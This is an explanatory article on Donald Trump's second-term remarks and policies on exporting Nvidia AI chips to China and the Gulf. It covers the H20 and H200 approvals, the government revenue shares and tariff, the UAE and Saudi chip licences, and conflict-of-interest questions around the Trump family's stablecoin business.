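# What Donald Trump has said about AI chips, China and Gulf investment deals in his second term

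## Which chips and rules was Trump talking about?

Since beginning his second term as US president in January 2025, Donald Trump has spoken often about who abroad may buy American AI chips, which models they may buy, and what the US government should get in return. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, a California company. The buyers are mainly in China, where the US has restricted sales since 2022, and in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. To follow his remarks, readers need some background, including how Nvidia's chips differ and who in the government decides which ones can be exported.

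### The chips

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers need these chips to train AI models and to run them. Training builds a model by running vast amounts of data through it, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference.

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces Nvidia's history from 1993, when Jensen Huang, now its chief executive, and two partners founded it to make graphics chips for personal computers. Video game graphics and AI both require many calculations at once. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used Nvidia chips for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph. Nvidia then moved its investment towards AI. Developers have since written much of their software for its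 chips, which makes switching difficult.

Nvidia has a large lead in volume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) estimates that the AI chips Google made for itself in 2025 had about a third of the combined computing power of Nvidia's output, and that those of Huawei, China's leading designer, had under 3 percent. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Permission to buy them is valuable because the supply of advanced factories and fast memory has not kept up with demand.

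Trump's remarks concern two generations of Nvidia chip, the older Hopper and the newer Blackwell. The H20 and H200 are both Hoppers, and the H20 is a less powerful version made for the Chinese market. The B300 is a full-strength Blackwell, and the B30A is a proposed half-size version for China. The two properties that matter most are how many calculations a chip completes per second and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves on and off the chip. Calculation speed largely determines a chip's usefulness for training, while memory bandwidth often matters more for inference.

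Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* gives the calculation rate used below for the H20, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) gives the H200's, and SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200* gives the B300's. The B30A's rate is half the B300's. Memory and price estimates come from a chart by the bank MUFG, *AI Chart Weekly* (2025).

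| Chip | Generation | 8-bit calculations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | $10,000–13,000 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about $30,000 |
| B30A (proposed) | Blackwell | about 2,250 trillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | $20,000–25,000 |
| B300 | Blackwell | 4,500 trillion | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | $50,000–55,000 |

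The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's computing speed but most of its memory bandwidth. That makes it poor for training but decent for inference, so calling it "weaker" is only partly accurate.

How much faster Blackwell is than the H200 depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. Using fewer bits makes calculation faster but less precise. Blackwell chips can use as few as 4 bits, while Hopper chips such as the H200 need at least 8. At 8 bits, the B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H200. In MUFG's chart, which uses the B300's 4-bit speed, the ratio is closer to four. Nvidia has advertised a thirtyfold gain for inference, but Khan and colleagues object that this figure compares a best case for Blackwell with a worst case for Hopper and ignores price. The H200 is from an older generation but may still be useful. Khan and colleagues estimate that a Chinese laboratory could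 use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more money.

### The rules

Until 2018, American firms could sell China a wide range of chips and chipmaking products. This trade earned them revenue and also helped Chinese firms become more competitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022, the Biden administration barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The reasoning was that the largest models take huge numbers of chips to train and run, so a country without enough chips would have fewer of them.

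Nvidia designed chips for China that fit just under the US export limits. It first offered the A800, a cut-down A100 announced in November 2022, and then the H800, a cut-down Hopper, in 2023. After the government tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia offered the H20. The published limit covered computing performance but not memory bandwidth, so the H20 could keep its fast memory. In April 2025 Trump's officials privately told the chip companies that bandwidth now counted as well, which brought the H20 under the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that as of December 2025 this was already US policy, though officials had not written it into the published regulations.

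The AI diffusion rule was much broader. The Biden administration issued it on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office, with compliance due from May 15. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different access, and even a government friendly to Washington could be in the second tier. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule as the first attempt to control the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

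Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule two days before the deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation with new paperwork and soured relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and the bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. On the same day, the bureau warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and diversion, in which an approved buyer passes controlled chips to a forbidden one. The administration was loosening access for friendly countries while keeping the China limits.

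### What a remark can change

An export control forbids selling a product to certain countries or buyers without a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular sale. Congress gave the president this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it day to day. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and that its regulations specify which destinations require a licence for each. The controls also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal share of American content.

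BIS judges each export licence application under a review policy set out in the regulations. Under a "presumption of denial", which applied to H200 sales to China until January 2026, BIS almost always refuses, and some lawyers regard the policy as a ban in practice. Under "case-by-case" review, an application that meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. The 2018 act also bars the government from charging any fee in connection with a licence application, a provision that drew little attention until Trump began asking for a share of chip sales.

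A president can order a change, and officials who work for him will usually carry it out. But his remark alone doesn't grant a licence, and a company that relied on it to ship chips would be breaking the law. A licence also doesn't oblige anyone to buy. For example, Trump announced in December 2025 that China could have the H200, and MUFG's chart from that week already marked the chip as approved for export. But BIS didn't change its review policy until mid-January, and in late February a Commerce official told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.

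Trump's public statements come in several forms, which are not equally good evidence. Official transcripts of his speeches, which go into a National Archives compilation of presidential documents, establish what he said, including digressions, but not whether he ordered anything. Posts on Truth Social, his own network, are closer to announcements because he chooses the text and timing, but they tend to lack the quantities, definitions and conditions a licence needs. Exchanges with reporters are the weakest guide to policy, because the question shapes the answer and he may be thinking aloud, though they can still be the best record of what he was considering. Regulations and licences determine what exporters may do.

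### The first statements, January 2025

A week after his inauguration, Trump spoke to House Republicans. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released an AI model that reportedly cost far less to develop than rival American models. In *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*, Trump (2025) said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win".

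The transcript confirms the wording, but Trump also made milder remarks. He twice hedged on whether the reports of a cheap Chinese method were true. If they were, he said, "I view that as a positive", because American companies could copy the method and spend less for the same result. He did not mention Nvidia or export controls, though both sides in the debate over export controls soon cited the episode. One side took DeepSeek as proof that China could manage with fewer chips, while the other pointed to DeepSeek's repeated statements that computing power was its biggest constraint.

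Elsewhere in the speech, Trump promised tariffs "in a very near future" on foreign-made computer chips, and spoke of a tax of 25, 50 or even 100 percent. He wanted to bring factories back from Taiwan. He mocked the Biden administration's subsidies for chipmakers, arguing that the companies had plenty of money and needed only a reason to build in America. He also put Taiwan's share of the chip business at about 98 percent. That is much closer to the truth for the most advanced processors than for chips in general, for which it is far too high. MUFG puts Taiwan's share of the value added in chip manufacturing in 2024 at 18 percent.

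A tariff is a tax on imports, while an export control restricts what companies can sell abroad. Both can apply to Nvidia's chips because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a broad tariff would have raised the price of AI computing for American companies first. Trump had threatened a broad tariff, but the one he imposed in January 2026, after a Commerce Department investigation opened in April 2025, was a 25 percent tariff on what his proclamation called "a very narrow category of semiconductors". It exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public agencies. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether the tariff will apply to any chip that stays in the United States.

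### Sell or withhold

The case for selling is that a country that cannot buy American chips will turn to another supplier or build its own. Its developers will then write software for the substitute, and their spending will fund better versions of it. An American ban also shields Huawei from competition in its home market, much as a tariff would. The Brookings Institution's *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* therefore argues that the United States should sell China highly capable chips, though not the very best, to weaken the incentive to build all-Huawei systems. In this view, if such systems spread, a strong American home market would not be enough to win the AI race. A second Brookings piece, *Ball game’s over*, applies similar reasoning to other countries and predicts that wider controls would do little except cut American companies off from world trade.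 Nvidia also has substantial revenue at stake, since China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its sales before the controls.

Opponents of selling the chips to China argue that computing power is the one input to AI in which the United States is far ahead, and that it would be odd to sell it. Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimate that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would shrink that to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Fast memory and factory time are also scarce, so making a Hopper chip for China may mean making one fewer Blackwell chip for an American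 buyer.

The two camps differ most over whether sales would slow China's own chipmaking. Brookings thinks sales would weaken China's incentive to make its own chips. Khan and colleagues think Beijing will subsidise its chipmakers and order companies to buy from them whatever Washington does, and that as long as Chinese factories cannot meet demand, each American chip adds to China's total supply. On present capacity, the evidence favours those who want to withhold chips. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. But that forecast covers only the next few years, and those who favour sales worry about what a protected Huawei would become after that. The three million H200s are also a scenario, and there were no sales in the first months of 2026.

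It is easier to argue for selling chips to countries that have no chip industry to protect and could plausibly buy from either the United States or China. The main objection to these sales is that the chips could be diverted, and that it may not be possible to hold a government to its promise to guard them.

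## What did Trump say and agree to in the Gulf?

From May 13 to 16, 2025, Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and dozens of American executives joined him along the way. His Commerce Department announced the end of the AI diffusion rule on the first day. Trump openly treated the trip as a sales tour. On the last morning, in Abu Dhabi, he said "we have a President of the United States doing the selling", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks During a Tour of the U.S.-U.A.E. Investment Exhibit* (2025).

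### Riyadh

Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. Trump told an investment forum in Riyadh that the whole trip was adding "over $1 trillion more", which he said covered both investment in America and foreigners "buying our products". The biggest purchase he named was $142 billion of American weapons (American Presidency Project, *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, 2025). That is equal to almost a quarter of the $600 billion, but an arms order is a sale rather than an investment in the United States.

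Nvidia announced that day that it would sell 18,000 of its latest Blackwell chips to Humain, the AI company that the Saudi state had just launched. MUFG estimates that a B300 costs about $50,000, which would make the order worth about $900 million. Nvidia still needed government approval to ship the chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that older Biden-era rules required approval for every sale of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and dropping the diffusion rule left those rules in place.

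### Abu Dhabi

On May 15 the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, told Trump that Emirati investment bodies planned to put $1.4 trillion into the United States over ten years. Trump replied that he had first heard of the plan from Sheikh Mohamed's brother, who had come to Washington a few weeks earlier. "We will work very hard to deserve it," he said, in the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2025). He added that other countries were wooing the UAE and that he knew it would never leave his side. He did not mention chip exports.

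The two presidents then attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes ten square miles of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt and powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus and American companies would operate it. Nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for data centres there to serve them quickly.

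Trump made his clearest statement about chips the next day, at a business roundtable. He said the two countries had agreed to "create a path" for the UAE to buy top American AI chips, which he called "a very big contract". Business Recorder carried the remark in a Reuters report, and the White House repeated the first part on its website.

A "path" suggests that the government would allow sales if buyers met certain conditions, which is closer to what followed than a contract would be. A contract has a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and Trump gave none of these.

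### The money

The announcements mixed together Gulf money promised to the United States, chip sales to the Gulf, and American-managed data centres in the Gulf. Only the first brings investment to America. Chip sales bring revenue to Nvidia and its suppliers, while a data centre in Abu Dhabi is an investment in Abu Dhabi, even if an American company runs it. Trump responded to this point by saying that American companies were doing well in the UAE and "the money that's made here comes back to us".

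The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) shows how mixed the totals were. It puts a price on only three of the new deals:

- $14.5 billion from Etihad Airways for Boeing aircraft with GE engines
- $4 billion for an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma
- $60 billion for oil and gas production with the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company

These total $78.5 billion, and most of the $60 billion seems to be American investment in the UAE. On the exhibit tour, the Emirati industry minister told Trump that the American partners had committed it, and their executives mostly described drilling and gas processing in the UAE. The White House also listed an Amazon cloud project at $181 billion, which is a forecast of what the project will add to the UAE's digital economy by 2033. It did not say whether the $200 billion includes this forecast, and it gave no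 price for any chip sale.

The UAE had already promised the $1.4 trillion in March 2025, and the new deals, worth $200 billion, equal one-seventh of it. It is unclear how much the two overlap. The White House counted only the $200 billion from the UAE in its "over $2 trillion" total for the trip, along with $600 billion from Saudi Arabia and $1.2 trillion from Qatar. Trump instead added the full $1.4 trillion to a national total that he already put above $10 trillion, and by the next morning he was saying "maybe $13 trillion".

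The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is worth more than two and a half times the country's 2024 economic output of roughly $540 billion. Spread over ten years, it would take $140 billion a year, about a quarter of that output. The Circuit's *Trump heads home after sewing up $200 billion in UAE deals* reported that Trump told the roundtable the UAE intended to spend the money "over the next couple of years", which would take more each year than the country's entire annual output.

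The Emirati funds can draw on decades of oil savings as well as current output, but their past investment is also far below the pledge. The White House put all Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, and the pledge implies four times that every year. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a Commerce Department rule of July 2026, values the same kind of investment at "over $1 trillion" without explaining the jump. The higher number probably includes shareholdings or promises.

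*Delivering on Promises*, by the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, gives a lower total of more than $100 billion since the visit. That figure includes trade as well as investment, and it counts announcements. Even by this generous measure, the UAE was some way behind the pace of its pledge.

### How many chips?

Neither government published a chip total in May 2025. Semafor, citing Reuters, reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier talks, a fifth of that total, and the rest would reportedly have gone to American companies with data centres in the country. Press reports also said the campus could eventually hold 2.5 million chips.

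The last figure is reasonable. Five gigawatts divided among 2.5 million chips is 2 kilowatts each. A Blackwell chip by itself draws between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts, and the rest has to run the other processors, the network and the cooling, which may be a little tight. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the campus would hold about 1.75 million chips.

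The same 2 kilowatts, with a price of $50,000 per chip, puts the various promises and permissions on one scale:

| Chips | What the number describes | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | Nvidia's first sale to Humain, announced May 2025 | 36 MW | $0.9 billion |
| 35,000 | Licensed for each of G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 70 MW | $1.75 billion |
| 100,000 | What G42 sought each year | 200 MW | $5 billion |
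| 500,000 | Reported yearly limit for the UAE | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| 600,000 | Humain's announced plan over three years | 1.2 GW | $30 billion |
| 2.5 million | Reported capacity of the full campus | 5 GW | $125 billion |

One year of chip purchases at the reported limit would therefore fill the campus's first phase, and five years of purchases would fill the whole site. If the UAE bought the full amount, it would spend $25 billion a year, and Trump's phrase "very big contract" would be fair.

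Washington published some of the terms in outline. The UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. It would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and guard against diversion. It would also work with Washington to check who was renting computing power, which the Commerce Department said was reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers. No official text gave the yearly limit, G42's share or the detailed security conditions, so outsiders could not tell what would count as a breach or how the United States would respond.

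### The risk from China

Critics worried that China could gain access to the chips in two ways. Someone might ship them there from the UAE, which has long been a transit point for controlled goods, or a Chinese company might rent time on chips that stayed in Abu Dhabi. Renting is harder to detect because no cargo crosses a border and the customer may use a subsidiary or a reseller. G42 drew particular suspicion because of its reported past ties to Huawei. Reuters reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that licences for companies like G42 were contentious inside the administration partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

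The administration replied that Americans would be in charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in his department's announcement that "American companies will operate the data centers" and that the agreement had "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". An American operator can count its machines, vet its customers and be prosecuted in the United States if it breaks the rules. The usual argument for selling chips also applied, since China is the UAE's largest trading partner and Huawei was a plausible alternative supplier.

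The reply is more convincing for chips that Microsoft or Oracle owns than for G42's own share. G42 already had permission to buy American chips when it announced in February 2026 "its intent to develop and implement" a stronger system for securing them (The National, 2026).

### November 2025: a bigger pledge and the first licences

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's de facto ruler, visited Washington in November 2025, and the Saudi investment pledge rose from $600 billion to about $1 trillion. At a US-Saudi forum there on November 19, Trump said he had named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, signed a defence agreement and agreed to sell it nearly 300 tanks, according to the transcript in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administration of Donald J. Trump, 2025* (2025).

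That month Commerce also approved the first large chip exports under the new policy, up to 35,000 Blackwells each for G42 and Humain, six months after Trump had spoken of a path to such sales. G42's share was about a third of what it had wanted for a single year. Just Security says the approvals moved slowly through a divided bureaucracy, and that Commerce reportedly held them back until it had pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. If so, the investments and the chips were linked in practice, though no public document specified how much investment was required for a given number of chips.

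Deliveries were even slower. Humain received at least some Blackwells in December 2025. By summer 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

### The war and the July 2026 rule

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and data centres in the Gulf were among Iran's first targets. Drones and missiles hit sites in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers in both countries were offline from early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that is the campus's first phase.

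The war also damaged the economic case for building data centres in the UAE. Just Security's analysts had estimated that, before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. When they assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital, building in the UAE earned less than building in the United States.

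Even so, the Trump administration widened access with the rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries, alongside American allies in Europe and Asia, and let approved buyers import AI chips without a licence. Commerce gave one of its reasons in the rule's background section, which states that the UAE "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. The section also presents the change as consistent with the May 2025 agreement, so the "path" had become a regulation after 14 months.

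The exemption is wide, but it does not cover everyone in the country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as an approval system for specific entities. The rule names:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

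Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, but they can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Bans on certain users and uses still apply to everyone.

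There is no public limit on quantity, as Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) noted, so the reported ceiling of 500,000 a year does not bind the approved buyers. Just Security points out that the government had limited remote Chinese access through the conditions of individual licences, which no longer apply once a buyer needs no licence. This seems to be the rule's most serious weakness, because it removes a safeguard that the administration had relied on when it defended the sales.

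The chips may also go somewhere other than the campus Trump saw in May 2025. In September 2026, Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cited a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites around the country. Power is another constraint, because the full project could use electricity equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Saudi Arabia got no equivalent rule in July, but Humain was pressing on. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported that the company was seeking $2.5 billion from investors and planning more than 6 gigawatts.

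### The Trump family's stablecoin

The brother Trump thanked for news of the $1.4 trillion is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42. Four days before Trump's inauguration, entities linked to Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, reportedly for half a billion dollars.

A second Emirati connection is MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi. MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer holds dollars in reserve and earns interest on them, so a $2 billion purchase can earn it tens of millions of dollars a year. The July rule contains one sentence on MGX, which states that BIS "intends to favorably review" licence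 applications involving the company.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt". Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she said he had personally made $263 million from the World Liberty deal. In a letter to Lutnick that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in August, she wrote that the administration had reportedly overruled its career staff, who had warned that the technology could reach China. She also pointed out that the UAE, unlike every other country in the favoured group, belongs to none of the international agreements that coordinate export controls.

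Commerce publicly explained the decision by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support in the war. The White House has said throughout the term that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and he has no conflict of interest. CNBC's report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule itself that the World Liberty dealings had influenced the decision.

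The order of events doesn't show whether the stake influenced the chip decisions. The stake came before every chip decision of the second term, so critics can connect it to any of them. But G42 waited ten months after the purchase for its first large licence and then received far less than it wanted, which makes a bribe seem less likely. The war could plausibly explain why the terms suddenly became generous in July 2026. It explains less well why the rule includes a sentence about MGX, an investment company, and the rule gives no separate reason for that.

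## What did Trump say about selling Nvidia chips to China and taking a share?

Trump set a specific government share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, whereas the Gulf deals paired chip permissions with investment pledges without stating how much investment the chips required. During 2025 his administration went from blocking the H20 to approving the much stronger H200, and the government's share rose from zero to 15 percent and then 25 percent. He has kept Blackwell chips out of every deal with China so far, though he has not always ruled them out.

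### The H20 and the "little deal"

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip and AMD's MI308 on national security grounds. Nvidia estimated that this would cost it $5.5 billion. In July both companies said that Washington would let them resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to an agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

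Trump gave another explanation when reporters asked him about it on August 11. He said Jensen Huang had wanted permission to sell the chip. Trump recalled telling him to "pay us as a country something" in return, "because I'm giving you a release" (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*). Trump had asked for 20 percent of the sales, and Huang had bargained him down to 15. "So we negotiated a little deal," Trump said.

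On $5 billion of sales, the government would receive $1 billion at 20 percent and $750 million at 15 percent, so Huang's bargaining would save Nvidia $250 million. Commerce would license the sales, and Nvidia would hand over part of the revenue. Trump did not explain when the money was due or what legal authority the government would use to collect it. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the next day that Commerce was still working out the details and that other companies might get similar terms. Nvidia would not confirm the 15 percent figure, saying only that it followed the government's rules and had not shipped an H20 to China "for months".

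### Is an "obsolete" chip harmless?

Trump defended the sale by arguing that the H20 hardly mattered. He called it "an old chip that China already has", in a different form and under a different name. He also said "it's obsolete and it still has a market", but buyers who pay $10,000 or more for a processor probably still find it useful.

In *Trump says Nvidia's H20 is 'obsolete'*, Combs reports objections from both parties. A group of Democratic senators wrote that many Chinese firms reportedly preferred the H20 to other controlled chips because of its memory and power efficiency. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called it "a stark improvement over what the Chinese can indigenously produce at scale". The phrase "at scale" is relevant to Trump's claim that China already had such a chip, because Huawei could make comparable processors but not nearly enough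 of them.

How much harm a weak chip can do also depends on how many China buys. With the prices and specifications given earlier, $5 billion buys the following:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 385,000–500,000 | about 167,000 |
| Combined 8-bit calculations per second | 114–148 quintillion | 330 quintillion |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 1.5–2 million TB/s | 0.8 million TB/s |
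| US government's share | $750 million (15%) | $1.25 billion (25%) |

The H200 is clearly the better purchase for training, but the H20 offers about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar, which helps with inference. A Chinese company with a popular chatbot could therefore make good use of the H20, which Trump regarded as junk.

Nvidia made a better case for the sale than Trump did. It said the H20 would win developers over to American technology and would not enhance "anyone's military capabilities". The first claim may be right, but only if the chip is good enough for developers to want, which is hard to reconcile with calling it obsolete. The second is hard to guarantee once the chips are in China, and Moolenaar expected some to reach a military supercomputer.

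The $750 million payment does not reduce any security risk from selling the H20 to China. If there is no such risk, the government had little reason to restrict the chip and is charging to lift its own restriction. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press that risking security for revenue was effectively the same as cutting the defence budget. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, objected that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either".

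### Blackwell and the first talks with Xi

At the August press conference, Trump called Blackwell "super-duper advanced" and said "I wouldn't make a deal with that". He then said he might agree if Nvidia "enhanced it in a negative way", and mentioned a figure of 30 to 50 percent.

Ruwitch understood the 30 to 50 percent as the government's cut of Blackwell sales. It was more likely the share of performance Nvidia would have to remove, because Trump was describing a weakened chip, and the B30A proposed for China is half of a B300. Taking 30 to 50 percent off a B300 leaves 2,250 to 3,150 trillion 8-bit calculations per second. Even the lower figure is more than seven times the H20's speed and somewhat above the H200's, so a "negatively enhanced" Blackwell would have been a large concession.

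Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October 2025. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, according to ABC News. In a CBS interview broadcast on November 2, Norah O'Donnell asked whether he would let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to China. He answered "No. No. We won't do that", according to Rev's transcript, *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview*. He said China could "deal with Nvidia", but not for the best chips: "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". When O'Donnell suggested that China would otherwise win the AI race, he said it would not necessarily win but "would certainly have an equal advantage".

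Taken literally, the word "anybody" ruled out allies as well, but that was never policy, and later that month Commerce licensed Blackwells for G42 and Humain. Trump's answer is better evidence of what he meant to withhold from China. His position on that had hardened since August, when he was still considering a reduced version of the chip.

### The H200 for 25 percent

On December 8, 2025, after weeks of discussion with his advisers, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. The deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, according to TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025). AMD and Intel would get similar terms. Trump said he had told Xi, who "responded positively".

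Trump's stated reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He also blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "'degraded' products that nobody wanted", and said that era was over. The H20 was such a product, yet four months earlier he had said it still had a market and had offered to consider a degraded Blackwell. He needed a new justification for the H200 because it was almost seven times as fast as the H20 and could not plausibly be called obsolete.

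Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave a more general justification in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January press release, saying that controls should change as technology does and that supervised H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia said that having Commerce vet the customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and security aims (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*).

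The post's only mention of money was that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) kept the stray dollar sign. The post did not specify who would pay or what the 25 percent applied to. The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025) called the meaning unclear. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) called the payment a surcharge, while TRT World described a fee that Chinese buyers would pay. Trump called it a tariff, which sounded like a mistake because the chips were exports, but five weeks later his administration did make it a tariff.

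### How the 25 percent became a tariff

Two measures that took effect on January 15, 2026 together force H200 chips bound for China through an American port, even though the simplest route from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to a Chinese customer bypasses the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's export rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moved the H200 and similar or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from another country still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). A sample from each shipment must also be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

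The other is Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), which puts a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. A White House fact sheet lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. The proclamation exempts chips for use in the United States, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation does not allow this, so the government keeps the money when the chips leave for China.

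Twenty-five percent of $5 billion in sales is $1.25 billion. But customs officers charge a tariff on the value declared at import, so the government would collect that much only if the declared value matched the sale price. The importer owes the duty, though it could try to pass the cost on to the Chinese buyer.

The proclamation is officially meant to reduce American dependence on foreign chips and encourage manufacturing at home. Taxing processors that stop in the United States for a laboratory test on their way to China does little for either aim, and makes more sense as a way to collect the 25 percent Trump had already announced.

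The export rule's other conditions are fairly strict:

- A chip must score under 21,000 on a measure that multiplies its speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the B300 at least 36,000. Memory bandwidth must be under 6.5 TB/s.
- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American users.
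- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

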